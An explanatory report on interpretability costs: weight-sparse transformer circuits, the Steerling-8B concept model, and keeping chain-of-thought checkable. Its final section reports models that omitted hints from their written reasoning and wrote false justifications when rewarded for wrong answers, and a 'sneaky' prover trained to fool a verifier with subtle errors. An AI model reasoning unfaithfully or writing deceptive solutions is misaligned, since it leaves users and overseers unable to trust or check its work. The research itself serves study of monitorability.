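To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, it closes a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. In a third, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, so that it can continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

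For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The search gives every node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to reduce the sum of the task loss and a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training data. The search stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

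A circuit found this way is sufficient if the model still does the task when every node outside the circuit is off, and necessary if the model fails when only the circuit's nodes are off. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits pass both tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, reports that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

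### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It depends on one attention head, a unit that lets a token draw information from earlier tokens. The head gives each earlier token a number called a key and the current token a number called a query. It attends most to the earlier token whose key has the largest product with the query, and copies a third number, the value, from that token.

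Suppose the code so far is `print('hello`. The model has to continue with `')` and not `")`. It does this in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects opening quotes. It is positive on both `("` and `('`. A second neuron tells them apart, being positive on `("` and negative on `('`.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query on the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the value from it. Here the value is negative, and that makes the single quote more probable.

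The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that somebody could work out the circuit without knowing the task in advance. When they checked these nodes on ordinary code, some responded to only one concept throughout, but others did not.

### Counting brackets, and a failure predicted in advance

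To count brackets, the model first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then attends equally to all the tokens so far, so it copies the average of these marks. The model uses that average to measure how deeply the list is nested. A second head applies a threshold, and if the average is high enough, the model closes the list with two brackets.

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. The following numbers are invented. Each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0.

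| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Short, nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Long, nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.15 separates the two short lists correctly. The long nested list falls below it, so a model that works this way would close it with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this from the circuit, then tested it on the whole model with nothing switched off. The model failed on long lists, and the failures tracked the weakening average. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake in the sparse model by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

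This is the best evidence in the paper that reading a model can help people control it. Gao and colleagues predicted an error on inputs they had not tried, and the prediction also held for models that had not been made readable. But this circuit took more work than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out 11 more attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers removed or rescaled some redundant parts by hand, and they doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

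The researchers analyzed only one other circuit by hand, which tracks a variable's type. The model copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its type, then later uses the name to find that place again. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked these tasks because they looked simple.

### What sparsity does to readability and capability

Across the tasks, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on its training data. At least with this method, making a model sparser at a fixed total size shrank its circuits further but raised its loss.

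Making the model wider eases the trade-off between capability and interpretability. If a layer of 1,000 neurons has 10,000 incoming nonzero weights, each neuron has ten. Doubling the layer to 2,000 neurons without adding nonzero weights leaves five per neuron, so each neuron has fewer connections to interpret. The model also becomes more capable, because training can choose from more places to put the same number of connections. Gao and colleagues found that wider models with equally many nonzero weights were both more capable and easier to interpret. This fits what Korznikov and colleagues found about layer width.

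The improvement has limits. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a comparable dense one, both to train and to produce each answer. If loss falls with compute at the rate Madsen and colleagues measured for ordinary text models, a sparse model trained with the same compute as a dense one would have a loss about 32 to 51% higher. The rate may well be different for code and for sparse models, so the percentages only indicate the order of magnitude. If compute doubles every six months, sparse models would reach a given loss roughly three to five years after dense ones.

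Setting most of a model's weights to zero makes it inefficient to run, in large part because the chip still multiplies by the zeros. Graphics chips get most of their speed from tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The chip copies neighbouring weights into fast memory as a block. When the zeros are scattered, almost every block contains a few nonzero weights, so the chip can't skip it. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the chip does about 1,000 multiplications for every one that affects the result.

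The chip's general-purpose units can skip the zero weights, but they are much slower than its tensor cores. On NVIDIA's H100, they do about 60 trillion operations a second, while the tensor cores do about 989 trillion. Going by these speeds alone, the general-purpose units should finish sooner once fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they do so only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered weights also takes time. Arranging the zeros in the regular 2:4 pattern at best doubles the speed of the tensor cores.

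Training also uses compute and memory that sparsity doesn't save. To determine which weights to keep, the procedure computes an update for every weight, including those at zero, and the optimiser stores running averages for all of them. The model also starts out dense and stays fairly dense for a large part of training. Many neurons end up never activating, which wastes more compute.

Gao and colleagues see considerable room for improvement, including faster methods for choosing which weights to keep and ways to revive inactive neurons. But they don't expect sparse models ever to run as efficiently as dense ones. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to carry each weight from memory to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic. In a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao accepts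 what he calls a "terrible cost" because sparse weights guarantee that the model's parts interact in only a few ways.

### Do the circuits show what the model really does?

A search that can switch off thousands of nodes might assemble a circuit that does the task in a way the whole model never uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. As in the original experiment, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, although on one of three tasks the advantage was small and appeared in only some of the models. The circuits also looked readable, but several tests suggested that the model was not using them.

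In one of them, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right continuation of a phrase such as "when Leo ran" was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model had learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Some nodes also had a different meaning in the circuit than in the full model. For example, one classified sentences as questions only in the circuit.

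Another test used sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. Only the first method works when both people are women. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences. Drori ran the search for circuits 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on mixed-gender pairs. Many of those gave the right word almost no probability when the genders matched, so they used the second method.

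Drori blames the search for this and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Drori's experiments also differ from OpenAI's in setting switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their average. This gave smaller circuits but, Drori suspects, less faithful ones. The bracket-counting result is harder to dismiss because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the full model. They concede that their tests fall short of the strictest standard, under which a node outside the circuit could take any value it has during normal use without affecting the task.

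### Reading single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short rule can state when a single nonzero weight matters, without searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions.

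A good rule identifies the places where the weight matters and leaves out the rest. The researchers tested this by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. To pass, the first restoration had to undo at least 75% of the damage to the model's loss, and the second at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens. The researchers repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text and counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score was reliably high.

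| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one fresh sample | Robust across ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and were trained on the same stories. By the strict count, the share of readable weights is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. The fresh samples matter because without them, as the first column shows, even Pythia would seem to have one readable weight in eight.

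Some of the rules are very specific. One weight in OpenAI's model matters for the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seems to respond to numbers in general has separate incoming weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the most readable model have no robust rule. Most of the model's parameters count as interpretable because zeros need no explanation, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, but everything the model does depends on the nonzero weights. More than 15% of those may be explainable, since the rules can only refer to nearby tokens and can't express an idea such as "inside an open string". Among the weights with the largest effect on the loss, about a quarter had a robust rule. The share of weights with a robust rule also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the order of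 the four models stayed the same. Even a robust rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far from the ones people use. They are small, trained only on Python, and tested on tasks with two possible answers. In the more complex circuits, concepts are still partly spread across several nodes that also have other functions. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, so a full explanation has to cover activation strength too. Even if the method worked perfectly, complex behaviour in a more capable model would produce enormous circuits, and the behaviour may have no simple description. Commenting on Leo Gao's forum post announcing the paper (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised the same concern about scale, saying that a model's high-level goals and principles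 presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

The researchers don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They propose to use sparse models as instruments for studying dense ones, through what they call bridges. A bridge is a pair of simple functions that translate the activations of a dense model into those of a sparse model and back. There is one before every attention layer and every MLP layer. The dense model already exists, and training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges together so that:

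- each translation comes close to the other model's actual activations
- a run that starts in one model and switches to the other partway through ends with nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

An engineer can then find a readable node in the sparse model, change its value, and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this with four-layer models. They gave the dense model code with a double-quoted string and changed the sparse node for the type of quote. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line starting with `return` as if it started with `while` and so should end in a colon. The probability of a colon also rose, but by less than in the first test.

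These are two hand-picked examples in tiny models, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. Even with bridges, a sparse model that reproduces everything a dense one does would need far more compute than the dense one. The team therefore suggests building a bridged sparse model for only one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusals. They would also like to train a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to learn which patterns to look for in larger ones. Upadhyay and colleagues' plan for small analog models has a similar purpose, but a bridge is trained to make the small model's computations correspond to the large one's.

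### Cheaper ways to get sparse models

Drori's code for training sparse models runs about three times faster than OpenAI's, which is useful but small next to a factor of 100. Starting with a finished dense model saves more compute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that penalises connections between tokens in the attention layers while keeping the loss near its original level. The resulting circuits are orders of magnitude smaller than those in dense models. The paper warns against treating them as complete explanations, and the method leaves the neurons in the MLP layers unchanged.

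Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, go further and replace every weight matrix in the attention and MLP layers. They approximate each matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

A row of new units sits between A and B. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B, so people can study it much like a neuron in a weight-sparse model. The method chooses A and B so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on some sample text.

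Yan and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and compared the result with a model that was trained to be sparse from the start and had the same number of nonzero weights. Replacing all 48 matrices gave a loss of 3.90, because the small errors in each layer add up. Further training of the nonzero weights lowered the loss to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the model trained sparse. The whole procedure used 20.6 million tokens, under 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train the other model. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were of similar quality. On the other two, switching off the circuits of the model trained sparse did little or no harm, while the circuits from Yan and colleagues' method still passed this test.

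The comparison leaves out the original training of GPT-2, which is reasonable if the aim is to inspect a model that already exists. About a third of the weights also stayed nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the result doesn't show that the same saving is possible where circuits are easiest to read. The zeros are still scattered, so graphics chips would handle the new matrices as badly as before. A company could avoid that by running the original model for its users and inspecting the sparse copy, but it would then have to check that the copy behaves the same way. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix.

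## What does it cost to route a language model's predictions through named concepts?

Training a model with sparse weights constrains every connection and takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute. A milder approach leaves the inside of the model dense and changes only the last step, so that people can trace each prediction to a list of concepts. The AI company Guide Labs used this approach to build Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The company reports a small loss of capability, but its like-for-like comparisons come from much smaller models. Part of each prediction also still bypasses the concepts.

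### Labelling the training text

Concept bottlenecks for images rely on people to label the training pictures. Nobody can label a trillion tokens by hand, and existing lists of concepts consisted of single words or covered one narrow task, such as sorting news articles. Madsen and colleagues therefore automated the labelling with a system called Atlas. They built it as follows:

1. They took 6.6 million documents, including web pages, papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each.
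2. A language model with 24 billion parameters wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. For a passage about a cartoon fishing trip, the tags included "anime", "storytelling" and "fishing-techniques". This gave 14 million different tags.
3. A program grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates until just over 33,000 concepts remained.
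4. They trained a small model to recognise these concepts and ran it over all the training text, about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and only 8 are relevant to AI alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts because the list reflects the content of the training text.

The labels are noisy. A language model rated how well each label fitted its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the small model's labels, the kind Steerling learned from, averaged 2.94. People who rated a sample of the same material scored it about 0.4 points higher.

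Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the concepts mean anything to people. For 100 concepts, they showed nine people the words most typical of text with a given label, but not the label. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The names from Atlas scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less. The language model evidently names concepts at least as well as people do, but not every cluster contains a clear concept.

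Labelling also takes compute that the scaling experiment below doesn't count. The small model has 0.6 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, running it over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. Developers can reuse the labels for other models.

### An exact sum

A transformer's last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, h. To score each token in its vocabulary, an ordinary model multiplies the numbers in h by the matching numbers in that token's stored list, W, and adds the products. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities.

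Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from the known concepts, which have labels. The model gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a list of numbers it has learned for that concept, and adds up the results. The second part, u, is computed the same way from about 101,000 unknown concepts, which the model forms during training without labels. The residual, ε, is the rest of h. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position.

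A token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits in the same way:

score = k·W + u·W + ε·W

Suppose the text so far is "The defendant answered the" and the hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 1). The known concept "court proceedings" has an activation of 0.8 and the learned numbers (1.5, 0), so it contributes (1.2, 0). The unknown concepts contribute (0.5, 0.6), which leaves a residual of (0.3, 0.4). If W is (2, 1) for "judge" and (0, 2) for "waiter", the scores are:

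| Part | "judge" | "waiter" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "court proceedings" | 2.4 | 0 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Residual | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total score | 5.0 | 2.0 |

A lead of 3 points makes "judge" about 20 times as probable as "waiter" (e³ ≈ 20). Without the contribution from "court proceedings", the lead would be 0.6 and "judge" would be only about 1.8 times as probable as "waiter". An engineer can do this calculation exactly for any concept and any token.

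The sum is exact, but it covers only the last step. It doesn't explain how the transformer computed its hidden state or why "court proceedings" was active, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A concept's name may also be incomplete. In their example, a concept called "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, so a user would misunderstand its contribution to each score even though that contribution is exact.

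The three parts always add up to h, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. At inference, Steerling therefore makes the same prediction it would make if it skipped the split. A strict concept bottleneck blocks information that no concept captures, but Steerling's residual passes it to the output, so the concepts can reduce capability only through their effect on training.

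### Making the model use its concepts

Unless training discouraged it, the model could bypass the concepts and send everything through the residual. Steerling's training therefore adds three losses to the usual text-prediction loss.

The concept loss compares the model's activations with the Atlas labels. Each label applies to a whole chunk, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk. If a concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. The second loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the correct known concepts leave out, and the third penalises the unknown concepts for repeating what the known ones represent. During training, the model also makes some predictions with the residual partly switched off.

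The second and third losses adjust only the part of the model that produces the unknown concepts. They don't change the transformer, which may be one reason the measured drop in capability is small.

For part of training, the correct labels randomly replace the model's own guesses about which known concepts are present. Madsen and colleagues tested how long to continue this replacement, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Continuing it half of the time gave concepts whose favoured words matched their names fairly well, scoring 3.7 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 when it was phased out early. Capability was the same in both cases, so a developer who tracked only capability would not have noticed that the names fit less well.

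### How much the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a token's score by ignoring signs:

share = (|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|)

In the example above, the share for "judge" is 4.0/5.0, or 0.8. The average share for Steerling-8B is 0.876, and it rose to 0.893 after the company trained the model to follow instructions.

This figure overstates how much of the prediction a person can read. It counts known and unknown concepts together, so some of the 0.876 passes through concepts that have no label. Because it ignores signs, it can also hide a large contribution from the residual. Suppose the known concepts add 3.0 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 3.0, and the residual adds 0.8. The concepts' share is 6.0/6.8, or 0.88, even though they cancel out and the final score comes entirely from the residual. Complete cancellation is probably rare, but an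 average share can't show how often the parts cancel to some degree.

An earlier version of the design had no residual, so everything had to pass through the concepts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described it in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained models of three sizes with and without concepts, and the average scores on five multiple-choice tests were almost the same. They called the penalty for using concepts a "fixed tax", meaning that it is small and stays the same as models grow.

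The later experiments by Madsen and colleagues gave a much worse result. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the residual raised the loss from the start of training to the end. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The researchers kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how removing it would affect larger models.

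The two results may differ because the later design compresses its unknown concepts about 15-fold. In another test, that compression alone lowered the concepts' share from about 0.90 to 0.80, so the compressed concepts may capture too little of the hidden state for the model to do without a residual. Whatever the reason, the small loss in capability reported for Steerling applies to a model that keeps an unexplained residual.

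### Is the cost fixed?

Steerling-8B is also a diffusion model, unlike most language models. It fills in a block of 64 masked tokens, in any order, before moving to the next block. Guide Labs chose this design partly because concepts often span several words. Training on masked text also teaches the model to handle missing words, so people can measure how much an input word mattered by masking it.

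Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without concepts, to separate the effect of the concepts from that of diffusion. The compute budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a factor of about 50, although they describe the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 250 times the largest budget in the experiment.

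The table shows how fast the best achievable loss falls with compute in each family and the estimated floor it approaches, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Family | Loss exponent | Floor in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
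| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The penalty would be the same at every scale only if the exponents within each pair were equal. They differ, and their intervals don't overlap. Madsen and colleagues call the difference between the exponents "fixed", but a constant difference means that the penalty changes with scale. On these numbers, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the compute multiplier by about a third for next-token models and by more than half for diffusion models.

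Madsen and colleagues attribute much of this trend to the smallest models, so it may not be good news for interpretable models. Every model gets the same library of concepts, whatever its size.

| Transformer | With concepts | Share taken up by the concept parts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 83 million | 89% |
| 198 million | 319 million | 38% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 6.0 billion | 5% |

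The smallest models use much of their compute on concepts, so their loss is unusually high. As models grow, concepts take up a smaller share of the compute, and the loss falls faster than it would from scale alone. This partly explains the steep curves, which should flatten once that share becomes negligible.

The estimated loss floors show the same distortion. An ordinary transformer can produce the same hidden states as a model with concepts, and therefore the same predictions, so adding concepts can't lower the loss reachable with unlimited compute. Yet the fitted floor is lower with concepts. Madsen and colleagues explain that it absorbs the curvature that the small models introduce. The effect on the best model size is also unclear. For next-token models, the exponent for the best size rises from 0.53 to 0.62 when they add concepts. For diffusion models, it is 0.63 without concepts,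 and they report both 0.69 and 0.50 with them.

The fit predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 nats against a measured 2.72. At the exponents in the table, that error of about 4% corresponds to roughly twice the compute, so a penalty of that size could go unnoticed. More importantly, the prediction concerns only models with concepts. It shows that their loss follows a regular curve, but not what loss the same compute would have achieved without concepts.

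The cost may also stop shrinking if the library grows. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. The hidden state of their largest test model has 3,840 numbers, so detecting a million known concepts would take 3.8 billion weights, two thirds as many as the transformer has. They would probably have to compress these weights too.

### Steerling-8B against other models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows four of the seven tests and the average over all seven. MMLU tests knowledge, and Math is a harder mathematics test than GSM8K.

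| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Math | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 67.3 |

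Steerling's average is about 11% below the mean of the other six models, but two of those are weak models that Steerling beats. It is 17% below the mean of the other four. LLaDA is the closest match in design because it is also a diffusion model. The two are level on HellaSwag, but Steerling trails by almost 20 points on MMLU and 26 on GSM8K.

It is impossible to tell how much of this gap comes from the concepts, because the comparison models are other developers' models, not copies of Steerling trained without concepts. The difference in compute could explain much of the gap. With the scaling exponent for ordinary next-token models, 2 to 16 times the compute lowers the loss by 4 to 15%.

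Mistakes in training that had little to do with concepts also hurt Steerling. Only slightly over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion training tokens were mathematics and code. Late in training, the masking schedule hid up to 80% of the text, and the MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. After the company trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with a better mixture of text and less masking, its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% and its MMLU score rose by 17 points.

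The extra training also taught the model to respond when someone amplifies a concept. Madsen and colleagues tested how this step affected capability by repeating a short training run with and without it. MMLU rose from 37.0% to 38.4%, GSM8K fell from 43.1% to 41.5%, and scores on three other tests barely changed, so the step itself caused little or no loss of capability.

Steerling compares less well after instruction training. On six tests, several of them harder, it averaged 33.6%, while five other instruction-trained models averaged 45.4%. DeepSeek 7B, which Steerling had beaten by two points on the earlier tests, was almost four points ahead. The developers trained these models on different instructions, so again the gap doesn't measure how much the concepts reduce performance.

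All these results come from Guide Labs, which offers Steerling-8B through its product Clarity and so has a commercial interest in showing that concepts reduce capability only slightly. Outsiders can repeat the benchmarks and check the sums because the company has released the model. Measuring the capability loss at this size would require training an identical second model without concepts, and Steerling's main training run alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours.

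### Do concepts become clearer as models grow?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that four measures of interpretability improved with compute in the company's models with concepts, both next-token and diffusion, contrary to the common expectation that larger models are harder to interpret. The measures were how accurately the models detect known concepts, how little the known and unknown concepts overlap, what share of each score passes through concepts, and how well each concept's name matches the words it promotes.

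Larger models mainly got better at detecting concepts and keeping the two groups apart, while more training text mainly improved the match between concepts and their names. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between these gains, because making the model larger means training it on less text. Guide Labs suggests that a larger hidden state has more room for a big library of concepts. Madsen and colleagues also cite Dravid and colleagues (2026), who found that recurring groups of neurons became more selective as the underlying model grew. But the four measures cover only the concept parts, so they don't show that the transformer beneath them becomes easier to understand.

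Three of the four properties of Steerling-8B came out close to a forecast based on compute alone. The overlap between known and unknown concepts was lower than that forecast, at 1.55 instead of 2.16, which the company presents as a better result than expected. But a more detailed formula, which uses model size and amount of text separately and fits the small models better, had given a forecast of 0.62, and the actual overlap was two and a half times that forecast.

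Later training can also undo the separation. The overlap rose sharply in the last third of Steerling's main training run, when the masking became heavy and the model had to rely more on its own concept predictions. Changes to the training brought the overlap down to 1.55, but instruction training raised it to 2.86. The more the two groups overlap, the less reliably a user can attribute an output to a named concept rather than an unnamed one. Developers who train an interpretable model to follow instructions or norms would therefore need to remeasure its interpretability afterwards.

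### Other designs

Madsen and colleagues describe some alternatives to named concepts for making a language model's last steps readable, all tested at a much smaller scale. Backpack language models learn several meanings, called sense vectors, for each word in the vocabulary and build predictions from them. This needs no labelled text, but the senses have no names, so a person has to work out what each one means. PRISM builds each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. This shows users which training text a prediction resembles, about 500 times faster than methods that estimate the influence of each training example.

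Steerling can also retrieve training text that resembles its output, but it uses a separate 808-gigabyte search index to do so. Madsen and colleagues stress that the retrieved text did not necessarily cause the output. PRISM makes the link to training examples part of the prediction itself, but it has no library of human concepts for describing those examples.

Concept embedding models, first developed for classification, loosen the bottleneck to recover accuracy by representing each concept with a list of numbers instead of one. The list can carry details that the concept's name doesn't mention. Steerling keeps one number per concept and passes such details through its unknown concepts and residual. Its users can at least see how much of a score comes from outside the named concepts, whereas a concept embedding model mixes the extra details into the numbers labelled with the concept's name.

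## What does it cost to keep a model's written reasoning checkable?

Steerling's concepts make the last step of each prediction readable, but the transformer beneath them stays opaque. Another approach accepts an opaque network and relies on what the model writes. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other models can read them. In experiments, keeping this text useful for checking the model's reasoning has lowered accuracy or required extra computation. It may also require giving up a more efficient architecture.

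### What the written steps leave out

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before it produces the next token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to the working a person jots down for a hard maths problem. Each intermediate result the model writes becomes part of the input for the next step. If a task needs more steps than the layers can carry out, some of the computation has to pass through the text, where others can see it.

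But a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its answer. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint isn't always false, though. Exame also cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them.

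Written reasoning can help people check that an answer is right, which researchers call legibility. It can also show them what led to the answer, which is closer to monitorability. For example, a proof can be perfectly legible but reveal nothing about how the model found the answer.

### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. Checking matters most on questions that the model often gets wrong,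 and the contractors struggled most on those.

To keep the solutions checkable, the researchers added a much smaller model, the verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The large model, the prover, plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. In both roles it has to write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect. Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong solution that any model like the prover could write.

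Training takes place in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The examples come from the original prover and, after the first round, from earlier rounds' provers as well.
2. They train the prover to convince this verifier, assigning it the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
3. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. Both models then go back to their original weights, and the new solutions join the verifier's training examples.

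The most effective reward compares several solutions to the same problem. Each solution's reward is its score minus the average score, or −1 if its score is below the average. The table shows the rewards for four invented solutions.

| Solution | Score above or below average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
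| Correct, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing earns no more than a wrong one. This pushes the prover towards clear solutions, but it may also explain some of the lost accuracy. A reward that put correctness first worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under that reward the two roles developed different writing styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths.

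Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. By the end, the helpful prover solved far more problems than the original model, and contractors could judge its solutions equally well. In a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws, contractors also had more trouble spotting the sneaky prover's later mistakes, which suggests that solutions that are hard for a small model to check are hard for people too.

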